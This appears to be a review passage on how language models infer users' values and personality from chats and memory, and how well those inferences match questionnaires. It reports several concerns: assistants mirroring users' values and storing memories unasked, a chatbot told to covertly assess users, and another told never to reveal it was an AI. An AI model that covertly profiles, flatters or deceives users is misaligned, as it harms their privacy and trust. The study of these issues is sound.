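Suppose remarks 1 and 4 come from separate passages and receive these scores for self-direction, while remarks 2 and 3 receive "no data".

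| Remark | Rating | Informativeness | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left a safe job | 4 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 4. "My own way" | 5 | 75 | 90 | 0.72 |

The combined score is (0.30 × 4 + 0.72 × 5) ÷ 1.02, or about 4.7. Agreeing with a compliment counts more than twice as much as giving up a job, because the formula gives more weight to clearly expressed values and doesn't account for who raised the subject.

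Such scores are hard to check against other text-based methods. Ye and colleagues applied their method to 791 blogs and compared the results with those of an older method that counts value-related words. For the four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two methods were only 0.04 to 0.09. They take the fact that the correlations are positive as support for their method, but correlations this small show barely any agreement. The older method is also a crude benchmark. In their example, it counts the word "goal" in a sentence about wanting to become a pilot as a sign of self-direction.

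### Answering a questionnaire in the user's place

The second design produces scores that researchers can compare directly with the user's own answers. Yun and colleagues had a model read each participant's chats, answer all 57 PVQ-RR items on that person's behalf and write down its reasoning for each answer.

The questionnaire has no "no data" option, so the model has to guess when the remarks don't bear on a value. The four remarks might bear on six of the 19 values, which leaves the model to guess the answers for the other 13, or 39 of the 57 items. The guesses may be sensible, since a model can fall back on how people usually answer, but they look the same as answers based on evidence.

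Bad guesses also distort the good answers once the scores are centred. If the model guesses one point too high on each of the 39 items, the mean rating rises by 39 ÷ 57, or 0.68. The centred scores for the six values with evidence then fall by 0.68, even if the model judged those values perfectly.

### Keeping a free-text description

In the third design, the model writes sentences about the user. This keeps details that a number would lose, but descriptions are hard to compare, and a small change in wording can make a single request look like a lasting trait. The table shows what each design might produce from the four remarks.

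| Design | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling each remark | Self-direction 4.7, high scores for stimulation and benevolence, "no data" for most other values | Drops the circumstances behind each remark |
| Answering a questionnaire | Scores for all 19 values | Most of the scores are guesses |
| Free-text description | "User left a secure job without regret, puts family first, is independent and admires bold companies." | Has no scale, and the last item belongs to the boss |

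ChatGPT's memory uses free text. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduces software developer Simon Willison's 2025 account of the summary ChatGPT had compiled about him. The summary had four headings, covering how he liked the assistant to respond, topics from past conversations, "helpful user insights" and technical data about his use. The insights included where he lived and his fondness for pelicans, though he commented that he has other interests. Another entry recorded that he often checked information by asking for recalculations or other sources. He might do this because he values accuracy or because he distrusts chatbots, and the summary doesn't show which.

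According to OpenAI's documentation, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes and summarises, users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". It is meant to save things like preferences and recurring tasks, and to leave out trivial or short-lived facts. It should also leave out sensitive information unless the user asks ChatGPT to save it. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have memory features too.

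ChatGPT creates most memory entries without an explicit request from the user. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT records, and found such a request behind only 4% of them. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests in other wording. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. It contrasts this with an OpenAI help page from about February 2026 that assured users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users do have some control, since they can review and delete entries.

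Most entries stay close to what users typed. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the entries with users' messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In others, ChatGPT read too much into what the user typed. One person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", though the person could have been making a playlist for a friend.

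Few of these entries recorded values directly. About half contained something psychological, and 73% of those recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. Only 11% of the psychological entries, or roughly 6% of all entries, recorded beliefs, which is where the researchers placed values. The psychological entries in ChatGPT's memory are therefore mostly about what people want, and values usually have to be inferred from that later.

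A stored profile affects an answer only if the software adds it to the text the model reads. Some systems add the whole profile, while others search for relevant entries and add only those. If the user who left a job asks about investing, a search might return the entry about quitting but miss "family comes first", even though dependants affect how much the user can afford to lose.

Profiles also need revision. An entry such as "Left a safe job last year" becomes false after a year unless it is dated, as many entries in Willison's summary were. A system can replace old entries, let the user correct them or give old evidence less weight. Koo and colleagues tried the last approach in pilot tests and saw no meaningful improvement. Old entries may also shape new ones. In Dash and colleagues' data, the share of an entry's words that appeared in the user's record rose from 70% to 84% when the researchers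 added memories from past conversations to that record. Some of that increase is inevitable, because a longer record contains more matching words.

### Readers disagree about what a text expresses

All three designs rely on a model's ability to recognise the values a text expresses, but people often disagree about what those values are. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts from the social network X. After learning the definitions of 19 values and passing a short test, each participant rated how strongly 30 posts expressed each value. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it strongly expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

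The researchers measured agreement by ranking the 19 values according to each person's ratings of a post and then correlating the rankings.

| What one reader's ranking was compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts that readers largely agreed about | 0.294 |
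| The trained model, calibrated to that reader | 0.334 |

For the calibration, each reader answered 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier test. A statistical model then used the answers to adjust its predictions for that reader.

The figures are low partly because of how agreement was measured. Most ratings were zero, so if two readers each saw one faint value in a post but picked different ones, their correlation was slightly negative. If a reader saw no values in a post, the correlation could not be calculated, so the researchers had to exclude such cases, even when both readers agreed that no values were present. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

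Some of the disagreement seems to come from readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including stimulation and personal security, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read.

Calibration helps user profiles less than the improvement suggests, because it fits the model to the values a reader sees in posts. This suits a social media feed, where the user is the reader, but a user profile is inferred from what the user writes, and the study did not ask the posts' writers what they valued. A calibrated model may predict very well which values the job-leaver would see in other people's posts without getting any better at inferring the job-leaver's own.

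### Models confuse neighbouring values

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, set a narrower task. They gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten original values, and asked them to rank the three values each text expressed most clearly. They ran 21 models and analysed the 20 that gave reliable output. The first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

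Real remarks are probably harder to classify than the test texts, because the researchers kept only texts that two other models had labelled identically. This excluded about two-thirds of the candidates they compared. Even so, two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the final texts, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable alternative readings. But ambiguity does not explain most of the errors, because the models' first choice was correct only 70.6% of the time even on the 611 texts where both annotators agreed with the official label.

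About half of the errors (50.9%) involved values next to each other on Schwartz's circle. The researchers estimated that this share would have been 24.4% if position on the circle made no difference. In several pairs of values, one was mistaken for the other more often than the reverse.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
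| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In the first row, models tended to interpret concern for everyone as care for particular people. In the second, they interpreted following a rule as wanting the safety it provides.

Errors that consistently go in one direction are worse for a profile than random ones because they do not cancel out as remarks accumulate, so more conversation would make the profile look more certain but leave it biased. Across the whole set of texts, the models overstated the share expressing openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated the share expressing conservation by 3.0.

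The bias also varies by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. A company that changes its model could therefore change its users' profiles even though the users haven't changed. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9% accuracy. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues discuss by name are fairly small and were given only the names of the values, so larger models with full definitions might do better.

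### Different relationships bring out different values

Even perfectly accurate labels would describe only the values a person expresses in the text. Koo and colleagues studied 18 people who supplied 79 chat logs, each from a different relationship or group. They tested whether value scores alone could identify which log a held-out conversation came from. The scores identified the correct log 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. People's expressed values therefore differ between relationships but overlap a lot.

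Before participants saw their results, the researchers asked them whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship than in another. When participants chose one of the two relationships, their choice matched the software's result 71.2% of the time. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the software had found for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for typical differences.

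Roles and topics explained some of the variation. One man's messages scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Another participant's messages scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible.

Conversations with an assistant are another setting, and many people use one mostly for work. A profile built from requests for code and sales reports could describe the user at work quite well but mislead the assistant when they ask about their marriage. It can also miss values that matter to them. One participant told the researchers that he valued achievement "way more than I expressed in conversations", and others saved important conversations for phone calls or meetings.

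The model also made mistakes because it lacked private context. It took one man's joke with his mother literally and gave him a low score for universalism. It read another man's effort on a project as concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". The researchers used a fairly small model to keep the messages on servers they controlled. They expect larger models to handle sarcasm better, but no model can recognise an inside joke from a conversation it has never seen.

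### When the assistant repeats the user's values

An assistant also influences the evidence about its users. Huang and colleagues looked for mirroring, which they define as the same value appearing on both sides of a conversation. It occurred in 20.1% of conversations in which the user expressed a value and Claude supported it, and in 1.2% of those in which Claude strongly resisted the user's values. The data are from February 2025, mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may behave differently.

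Mirroring can be harmless, since a good answer often restates what the user wants, but it becomes a problem when a model later treats the conversation as evidence of the user's values. Remark 1 left open whether the job-leaver valued independence. The assistant praised their independence anyway, the user agreed in remark 4, and the labelling model gave that agreement the higher weight. If the assistant then presents its investment advice as a way to stay independent, the user may agree again, and one ambiguous remark will have led to several pieces of apparent evidence.

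Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the user or Claude had expressed a shared value first, so their figures do not show how often Claude influenced the user. Such influence may also change the user's values temporarily, as in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues where a short chat shifted the values people reported.

Designers could keep both sides of the conversation and have the model record who mentioned each value first. Remark 4 would then count as agreement with the assistant and add little to the score for self-direction. Deleting the assistant's messages before labelling would not solve the problem, because "Exactly" can't be interpreted without the sentence before it.

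## How closely inferred values match the value questionnaire

Few studies have used a language model to infer people's values from real conversations and checked the results against a questionnaire. Yun and colleagues give the most detailed results, from 20 people in their twenties whom they recruited through personal and professional contacts.

### A month of chat and 57 predicted answers

The participants texted a chatbot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend and never say it was an AI. Participants had to complete only eight five-minute sessions, but on average they chatted for 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages over about 24 days. Their topics ranged from rodeos and video games to academic pressure and burnout.

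Day's main instructions did not mention values, because the researchers wanted them to come up naturally. But at the start of each session, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy for the chat. One version of Gemini's instructions asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values" and about topics to explore more deeply. So the chats probably revealed more than the same amount of ordinary assistant use would.

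Gemini also answered the PVQ-RR for each participant. For every item, it gave a reply in the person's voice, a score, a confidence level and evidence from the chats. Participants answered the same 57 items themselves and were told to describe who they were, not who they would like to be.

Gemini's score matched the participant's exactly for 30.1% of answers and was within one point for 63.6%. The results for individual values imply that about 16% of its answers were off by three points or more. At the level of whole values, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. (A rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size.)

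### What counts as better than guessing

Gemini's inferred scores clearly matched the questionnaire more closely than two random scores would match each other. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 6 at random, six of the 36 equally likely pairs match and ten differ by one, so they agree exactly 16.7% of the time and come within one point 44.4% of the time.

Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because people's answers cluster. Suppose that, for one portrait, 10% of people answer 3, 20% answer 4, 40% answer 5 and 30% answer 6. A model that read no messages and always answered 5 would be exactly right 40% of the time and within one point 90% of the time.

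Yun and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa for each value, which gives no credit for this trick:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired answers ÷ average squared gap if the answers were paired at random)

Squaring the gaps makes a three-point miss count nine times as much as a one-point miss. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the predictions fit the right person no better than they fit a randomly chosen participant. A model that gives everyone the same answer always scores 0.

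| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
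| Two random answers | 16.7% | 44.4% | 0 |

Self-direction of thought, which means forming one's own views, has one of the highest rates of agreement within one point but the lowest kappa. Gemini may have had few real differences between participants to detect. Participants' answers to the three items had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.18, probably because nearly everyone answered similarly and the remaining differences were mostly noise. For humility, Gemini came within one point less often, but its scores tracked the differences between participants much better.

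The 19 kappas average about 0.25, so the squared gaps were roughly a quarter smaller than they would have been with random pairing. This slightly understates what Gemini picked up, because kappa also penalises a model that ranks people correctly but scores them all too low. Gemini tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power. The researchers suggest removing this kind of error by adjusting each value's scores against people's own reports.

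Gemini's answers were about as consistent within each value as the participants' were, with a median alpha of 0.78 against 0.72, though this doesn't prove they were accurate. The clearest exception was power over resources, where Gemini's alpha was −0.12. Gemini distinguished between wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be wealthy and wanting to show off expensive things, whereas participants who endorsed one of these tended to endorse the others.

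### Knowing the person or knowing people in general

Distinctive accuracy is how accurately a profile captures the ways a person differs from the average person. A profile can look accurate without capturing any of these differences. The table illustrates this with invented centred scores for the person who left a safe job.

| Value | Average person | Job-leaver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to oneself | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
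| Self-direction | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Personal security | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Stimulation | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Power over people | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

A model that gave every user the average person's profile would correlate at 0.81 with the job-leaver's scores, but it would miss that the job-leaver cares much more about novelty than most people do and less about safety. To have distinctive accuracy, a model must predict the differences in the last column.

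The 0.58 figure is a correlation across values, so it may partly reflect the ranking of values that most people share. Yun and colleagues could have checked how much by also predicting each participant's profile from the average of the other 19 questionnaires, and scoring that prediction in the same way as Gemini's answers. If the average also scored about 0.58, reading the chats would have added nothing to that figure, and the lower the average scored, the more the chats would have added.

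The kappas are better evidence of distinctive accuracy, and they suggest that Gemini learned a little about individuals. All of these figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 young participants. Yun and colleagues present them as descriptive benchmarks, since their main aim was to study how people react to such inferences.

Models have a similar weakness when they describe whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates of social norms with survey averages from different societies. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for each situation, so a model could not score higher just by identifying behaviour that people dislike everywhere. The average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33.

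### How the model misread people

Gemini's reasoning for each item, which participants could read, shows how some of the errors arose. One man gave a 5 to the portrait of someone who wants a secure and stable country. Gemini answered 2 for him because the subject had never come up. Few people discuss national security with a friend, however much they care about it, so his silence was very weak evidence of indifference.

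Gemini did better with another man who had not raised the subject either. It inferred a rating of 5 from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, which matched the rating he gave himself. He found the reasoning strikingly precise. One correct answer could be luck, though, and the kappa of 0.08 for societal security suggests Gemini could not do this reliably.

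Other errors came from reading too much into details. Gemini gave one participant a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself a 5, and he called the link "super forced". Someone who looks for cheap food may be short of money and want more of it, so the kebab is weak evidence of how much he wants to be wealthy.

Gemini also confused feelings that sound alike. A woman had described herself as "embarrassed to exist", so Gemini gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with 95% confidence. She had answered 3 and said that she did not really care what others thought of her. The item is part of the value "face", which concerns public image, but her embarrassment was private. Another participant made the same complaint about how Gemini had interpreted his self-criticism. A system designed to store only the inferences a model is sure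 about could therefore still store errors like these.

Gemini misjudged some users' values because they were talking to a chatbot rather than a person. One man enjoyed provoking Day to see how it would react. Gemini interpreted this as a desire to control people and gave him a 5 for power, although he had given himself a 2. He explained that he was curious, and teasing a chatbot is poor evidence of how someone wants to treat people.

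Mismatches were not always clearly the model's fault. One man who had rated caring for nature a 6 was surprised that Gemini had scored him no higher than 2 even though he had talked about meditation. The connection was obvious to him, but many people meditate without thinking much about the environment, so a friend who knew him only from those chats might have missed it too.

### When the questionnaire was in doubt

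In other cases, participants decided their own answers were the problem. One woman found that she had misread some items about leadership and that Gemini's interpretation was correct. A man realised from Gemini's reasoning that he had misunderstood some questions. Another participant hesitated over "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

A Korean participant said that people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might give stronger answers if she took the questionnaire again. Centring cannot fully correct for this tendency, because it doesn't change how close together a person's scores are.

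Sometimes both scores were defensible. One woman rated caring for nature a 5 on the questionnaire, while Gemini gave her a 2. She thought the lower score was fair because she cared about nature but did little to protect it. The scores differed because her answer reflected her ideal, while Gemini's score was based on signs of action.

These admissions are weaker evidence for Gemini than they seem, because participants made many of them after reading its fluent explanations, which may have persuaded some people. In the blind comparison, which avoids that problem, participants chose between a chart based on their own questionnaire and one based on Gemini's answers before learning which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five chose Gemini's. If the charts had been equally convincing, the chance of 15 or more people choosing the questionnaire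 chart would have been about 2%.

The comparison somewhat favoured the questionnaire, since participants may have remembered their answers. It also assumes that people can recognise an accurate profile, which is uncertain. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), which studied personality rather than values, participants rated the accuracy of two profiles of themselves, one based on a chat and the other on a questionnaire. Both averaged about 4 out of 5. People who found one profile accurate also tended to find the other accurate, so the ratings may partly reflect how readily people accept descriptions of themselves.

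### Spoken narratives tested against the average profile

Zenimoto and Higashinaka (2026), in *個人の価値観を理解するための語り音声データの収集と分析* (roughly, "Collecting and analysing spoken narratives to understand personal values"), did compare a model with the average profile. They recruited 100 native Japanese speakers, from teenagers to people in their sixties. Each recorded ten unscripted narratives of three to five minutes, as if talking to a listener, and then completed the PVQ-RR. This produced 1,000 narratives, about 40 minutes of speech per person.

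The researchers gave half of the speakers definitions of Schwartz's ten original values and asked them to talk about each one. The other half chose their own topics, such as freedom, love or family. A small model, Qwen3-14B, read all ten transcripts from each speaker. For each of the 45 pairs of values, it judged which value mattered more to the speaker, or whether both mattered equally. The baseline ignored the transcripts and ranked the values by their average scores among 90 other speakers.

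Simple accuracy would not have shown whether a model had inferred a speaker's own values or was relying on what most people value. For example, 95 of the 100 speakers rated hedonism above power, so a model that always gave that answer would be right 95% of the time for that pair. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each of the three possible answers. Always giving the same answer scores about one-third on this measure.

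| Speakers | Average profile | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to discuss the ten values | 0.362 | 0.400 |
| Chose their own topics | 0.336 | 0.395 |
| Everyone | 0.336 | 0.393 |

The model did better than the average profile, so the narratives contained information about individual speakers. But the gain was less than six percentage points, even with 40 minutes of speech per person. Few users will talk to an assistant about themselves for that long, though most will give it other evidence, such as requests and decisions.

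Telling people to discuss their values barely helped. The difference between 0.400 and 0.395 is too small to mean much with 50 different people in each group. The model's lead over the average profile was smaller for the speakers who had discussed the ten values, although Zenimoto and Higashinaka had expected those speakers to be easier to assess.

One of their examples suggests why they were not. A speaker said power was very important because those who held it had ruled society since ancient times, yet power was the lowest of that speaker's ten values on the questionnaire. Calling something important can mean that it matters in the world, and a question about a value invites that kind of answer. The contrast between the groups was also weaker than it sounds. Words such as "freedom", "growth", "diversity" and "justice" were especially common among the speakers who chose their own topics,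 so many of them were talking about values anyway.

Balanced accuracy has drawbacks of its own because it weights the three possible answers equally, however few speakers each applies to. The model's best result was 0.63, for hedonism against power, but two of the three answers applied to only five speakers. Exact ties between two values are probably uncommon, but a model that never predicted one could score no higher than 0.67 on most pairs, even if it were right about everyone else.

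Three pairs scored only 0.28, below the baseline. Two of them, universalism with benevolence and tradition with conformity, are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and models also confuse neighbouring values when they label short texts. Zenimoto and Higashinaka suggest using a larger model and telling it which values usually rank high. Telling it this could improve simple accuracy just by moving its estimates closer to the average profile, so researchers would still need to compare the results with the baseline.

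### Checks against other evidence

Word counts offer some evidence that people's writing reflects their reported values. In *From Affect to Values*, Chen and Ye (2025) translated an English dictionary of value-related words into Chinese and expanded it. They counted these words in texts by 230 people and found that the counts correlated with those people's self-reported values. They did not use a language model to interpret the texts, so their results do not show how accurate an assistant's inferences would be.

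*EAVIT* (2025), named after a method for identifying values in text, used the survey answers of 20 real people but not their own words. The researchers had simulated versions of these people give opinions on 20 social topics, inferred values from the resulting texts and compared them with the survey answers. Success in such a test shows that software can recover values from text written to express them. It doesn't show that software can do the same with real users' conversations, in which people joke, quote other people and leave most of their values unstated.

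A text can also seem to express a value without appealing to people who hold it. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took texts from two datasets in which people or models had labelled the values. They asked new participants how similar each text was to their own thoughts and compared the answers with the participants' scores on a value questionnaire. The comparison supported the original label for only 5% of the texts sampled from one dataset and 10% from the other.

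Han and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the labellers' biases and stereotypes. It may also arise because agreeing with a statement depends on much more than one value. Someone who values stimulation might still reject "I'd quit tomorrow if I got bored" because they have children to support. The test used texts that people read, not ones they wrote, so it bears most directly on inferences from a user's reactions. The mismatch also means that a model can match human labellers closely and still predict the user's questionnaire answers poorly.

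Expert readers are another possible benchmark, but they disagree too. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts identified the three most prominent values in each of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Their agreement was 0.389, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four language models came close to the experts' level at choosing the right three values but was weaker at ranking them.

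All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. In the chatbot study, Gemini was biased towards self-direction instead, so a correction that reduces errors for one model and setting may increase them for another. Two of the models' answers also varied less across differently worded instructions than the experts' answers varied from one another, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The interviewees did not complete a values questionnaire, so the interview study cannot show whether the experts or the models were closer to how the interviewees saw themselves.

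A newer dataset would let researchers test whether a model has learned about a person or only about their culture. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants answered 21 Schwartz items twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture, and described their personal values in their own words. Researchers could test whether a model that reads a description predicts the writer's answers about themselves better than the average answers from the writer's country do. However, participants wrote the descriptions on request, so the test would measure how well values can be inferred when people are asked about them, not from everyday chat.

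## How much a few remarks reveal about a person

Researchers have studied how well models infer personality from conversation much more thoroughly than how well they infer values. Most of the personality studies use the Big Five, the standard set of traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). They usually compare a model's inferred scores with people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The statistical lessons from this work apply to values too, but the accuracy figures may not.

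### Fifteen messages to a chatbot

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then complete a 60-item personality questionnaire. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with one of three sets of instructions. Afterwards, GPT-4 used the transcript to rate each user three times on every trait, from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

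| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with self-report | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits without letting them know | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user and get a sense of their character | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

The last row is the closest to passive inference from ordinary use, and its chats contained very little usable evidence. The researchers also told about half the participants to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and the rest to use the chatbot however they liked. These instructions made no significant difference to accuracy, so the chatbot's questions seem to have mattered more than how the user approached the chat.

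Participants rated the chats that secretly assessed them about as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted chats, and more natural than chats with the ordinary assistant. An assistant could therefore switch from passively inferring what a user is like to actively drawing it out without making the conversation feel worse.

The figures for single traits are rough because each combination of instructions had fewer than 110 participants. The highest correlation in the assistant condition, 0.209 for agreeableness, has a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 0.003 to 0.398. Peters and colleagues point out that people who turn to an assistant because they need help might reveal more than people who use one for a study.

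### What a correlation means for one user

If the inferred scores and the questionnaire scores both follow the normal bell curve, the chance that a model places someone on the correct side of the median is:

Chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The formula comes from the geometry of a round cloud of dots, one for each person, with two lines through its centre. A dot's position along one line is that person's questionnaire score, and its position along the other is their inferred score. The cosine of the angle between the lines is *r*. The two scores put a person on different sides of the median only if their dot lies in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. When *r* is 0, the lines are at right angles and the wedges cover half of the cloud, so the model is right half of the time. As *r* approaches 1, the wedges narrow and the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

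Extreme scores are more informative than scores near the middle, but they also mislead more if an assistant takes them literally. The best estimate of a person's questionnaire score is closer to the average than their inferred score is:

Estimated distance from average = *r* × inferred distance from average

This adjustment, called shrinkage, measures distances in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of how spread out scores are. About 2% of people score more than two SDs above the average.

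Suppose a model reads the chats of the user who left a safe job and estimates their openness at two standard deviations above average. The table shows what that estimate would mean at each level of accuracy in the experiment.

| Correlation | Chance of placing a typical user on the correct side of the median | Best estimate of the job-leaver's openness | Chance that the job-leaver is above average |
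|---|---|---|---|
| 0.117 (ordinary assistant) | 53.7% | 0.23 SDs above average | 59% |
| 0.218 (getting acquainted) | 57.0% | 0.44 SDs above average | 67% |
| 0.443 (seeking trait information) | 64.6% | 0.89 SDs above average | 84% |

With the ordinary assistant, a score that looks higher than 98% of people's is evidence that the job-leaver is slightly more open than average. The share of the original uncertainty that remains after the chat is the square root of 1 − *r*². When *r* is 0.117, this share is 99.3%, so the chat removes less than 1% of the uncertainty. When *r* is 0.443, the chat removes about 10%.

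Shrinkage works only if developers first correct scores that are too high or too low for everybody. GPT-4's ratings were lower than participants' own on all five traits, by about 0.4 points for openness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. An assistant that used these ratings uncorrected would treat most users as unusually calm and reserved. This error does not show up in a correlation, which stays the same if a model subtracts a point from everyone's score.

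*From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) found a similar problem in short spoken answers from 374 people in China. A language model that scored the answers directly ranked people somewhat accurately, particularly on extraversion, but its squared errors were larger than if it had given everyone the average score. Another method first sorted the evidence and then learned from people's questionnaire scores how to weight it. Its average correlation was 0.264, and its squared errors were about 7% smaller than if it had given everyone the average score.

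Yang and Li warn that pulling scores towards the average hides the people who differ most from it. But evidence this weak only supports a profile close to the average for most users.

### Why other studies report higher or lower accuracy

More text does not always help. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, analysed interviews with 518 American adults who had completed questionnaires. The interviews averaged about 3,000 words and covered the previous day, a difficult situation in the person's life and recent good and bad events. The correlation between the models' estimates and the questionnaire results was at most 0.27 for any single item and 0.25 for any trait.

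A newer model did not help either. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported the same maximum correlation of 0.27 without GPT-5 mini. In the later version, GPT-5 mini's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.20 for conscientiousness and −0.11 for extraversion. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so larger current ones may do better.

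Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models mistook temporary states for lasting traits. *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the case of a student who had just been through sorority recruitment, a week full of parties and new friends. GPT-5 mini gave her 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but she had scored 2.0 on the questionnaire. A model could make the same mistake with the job-leaver's remark, since one bold decision may reflect an unusual month.

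The researchers had also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, which may have deleted useful cues. This probably wasn't the main problem, though. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) kept the same interviews in conversational form, and GPT-5 mini still did no better than 0.16 on any trait.

The questionnaire also introduced error because it had only two items per trait. Its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Even so, a perfect model could have reached a correlation of about 0.83 for conscientiousness, so noise in the questionnaire explains little of the shortfall.

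Training made a much larger difference. In the 2026 study, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but −0.14 for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that models trained for the task also gave the best scores for written answers, while those without task-specific training gave the worst.

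The 0.72 needs checking before anyone relies on it. Corrected for noise in the questionnaire, it rises to about 0.86, which would make an interview about recent events nearly as good as a second personality questionnaire. The result comes from a single test group of about 100 people. The participants came from five populations, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the questions varied between populations. If average conscientiousness differs between these populations, the model could have scored well partly by recognising a firefighter and predicting the firefighters' average. Testing the model within each population would show how well it distinguishes individuals.

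Questions designed to reveal traits also help, as they did for Peters and colleagues. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. The questions were about specific behaviour, such as how the person had handled a recent mistake. Correlations between scores from the conversations and from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers call the two methods' scores equivalent for three traits, but they tested only whether the group averages differed, and two methods can produce the same average while disagreeing about every person in the group.

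| Study | What the model read | Correlation with self-report | Chance of the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to an ordinary assistant | 0.12 on average | 54% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Interviews about recent events, no special training | −0.11 to 0.25 | At most 58% |
| Peters and colleagues | 15 messages to a chatbot seeking trait information | 0.44 on average | 65% |
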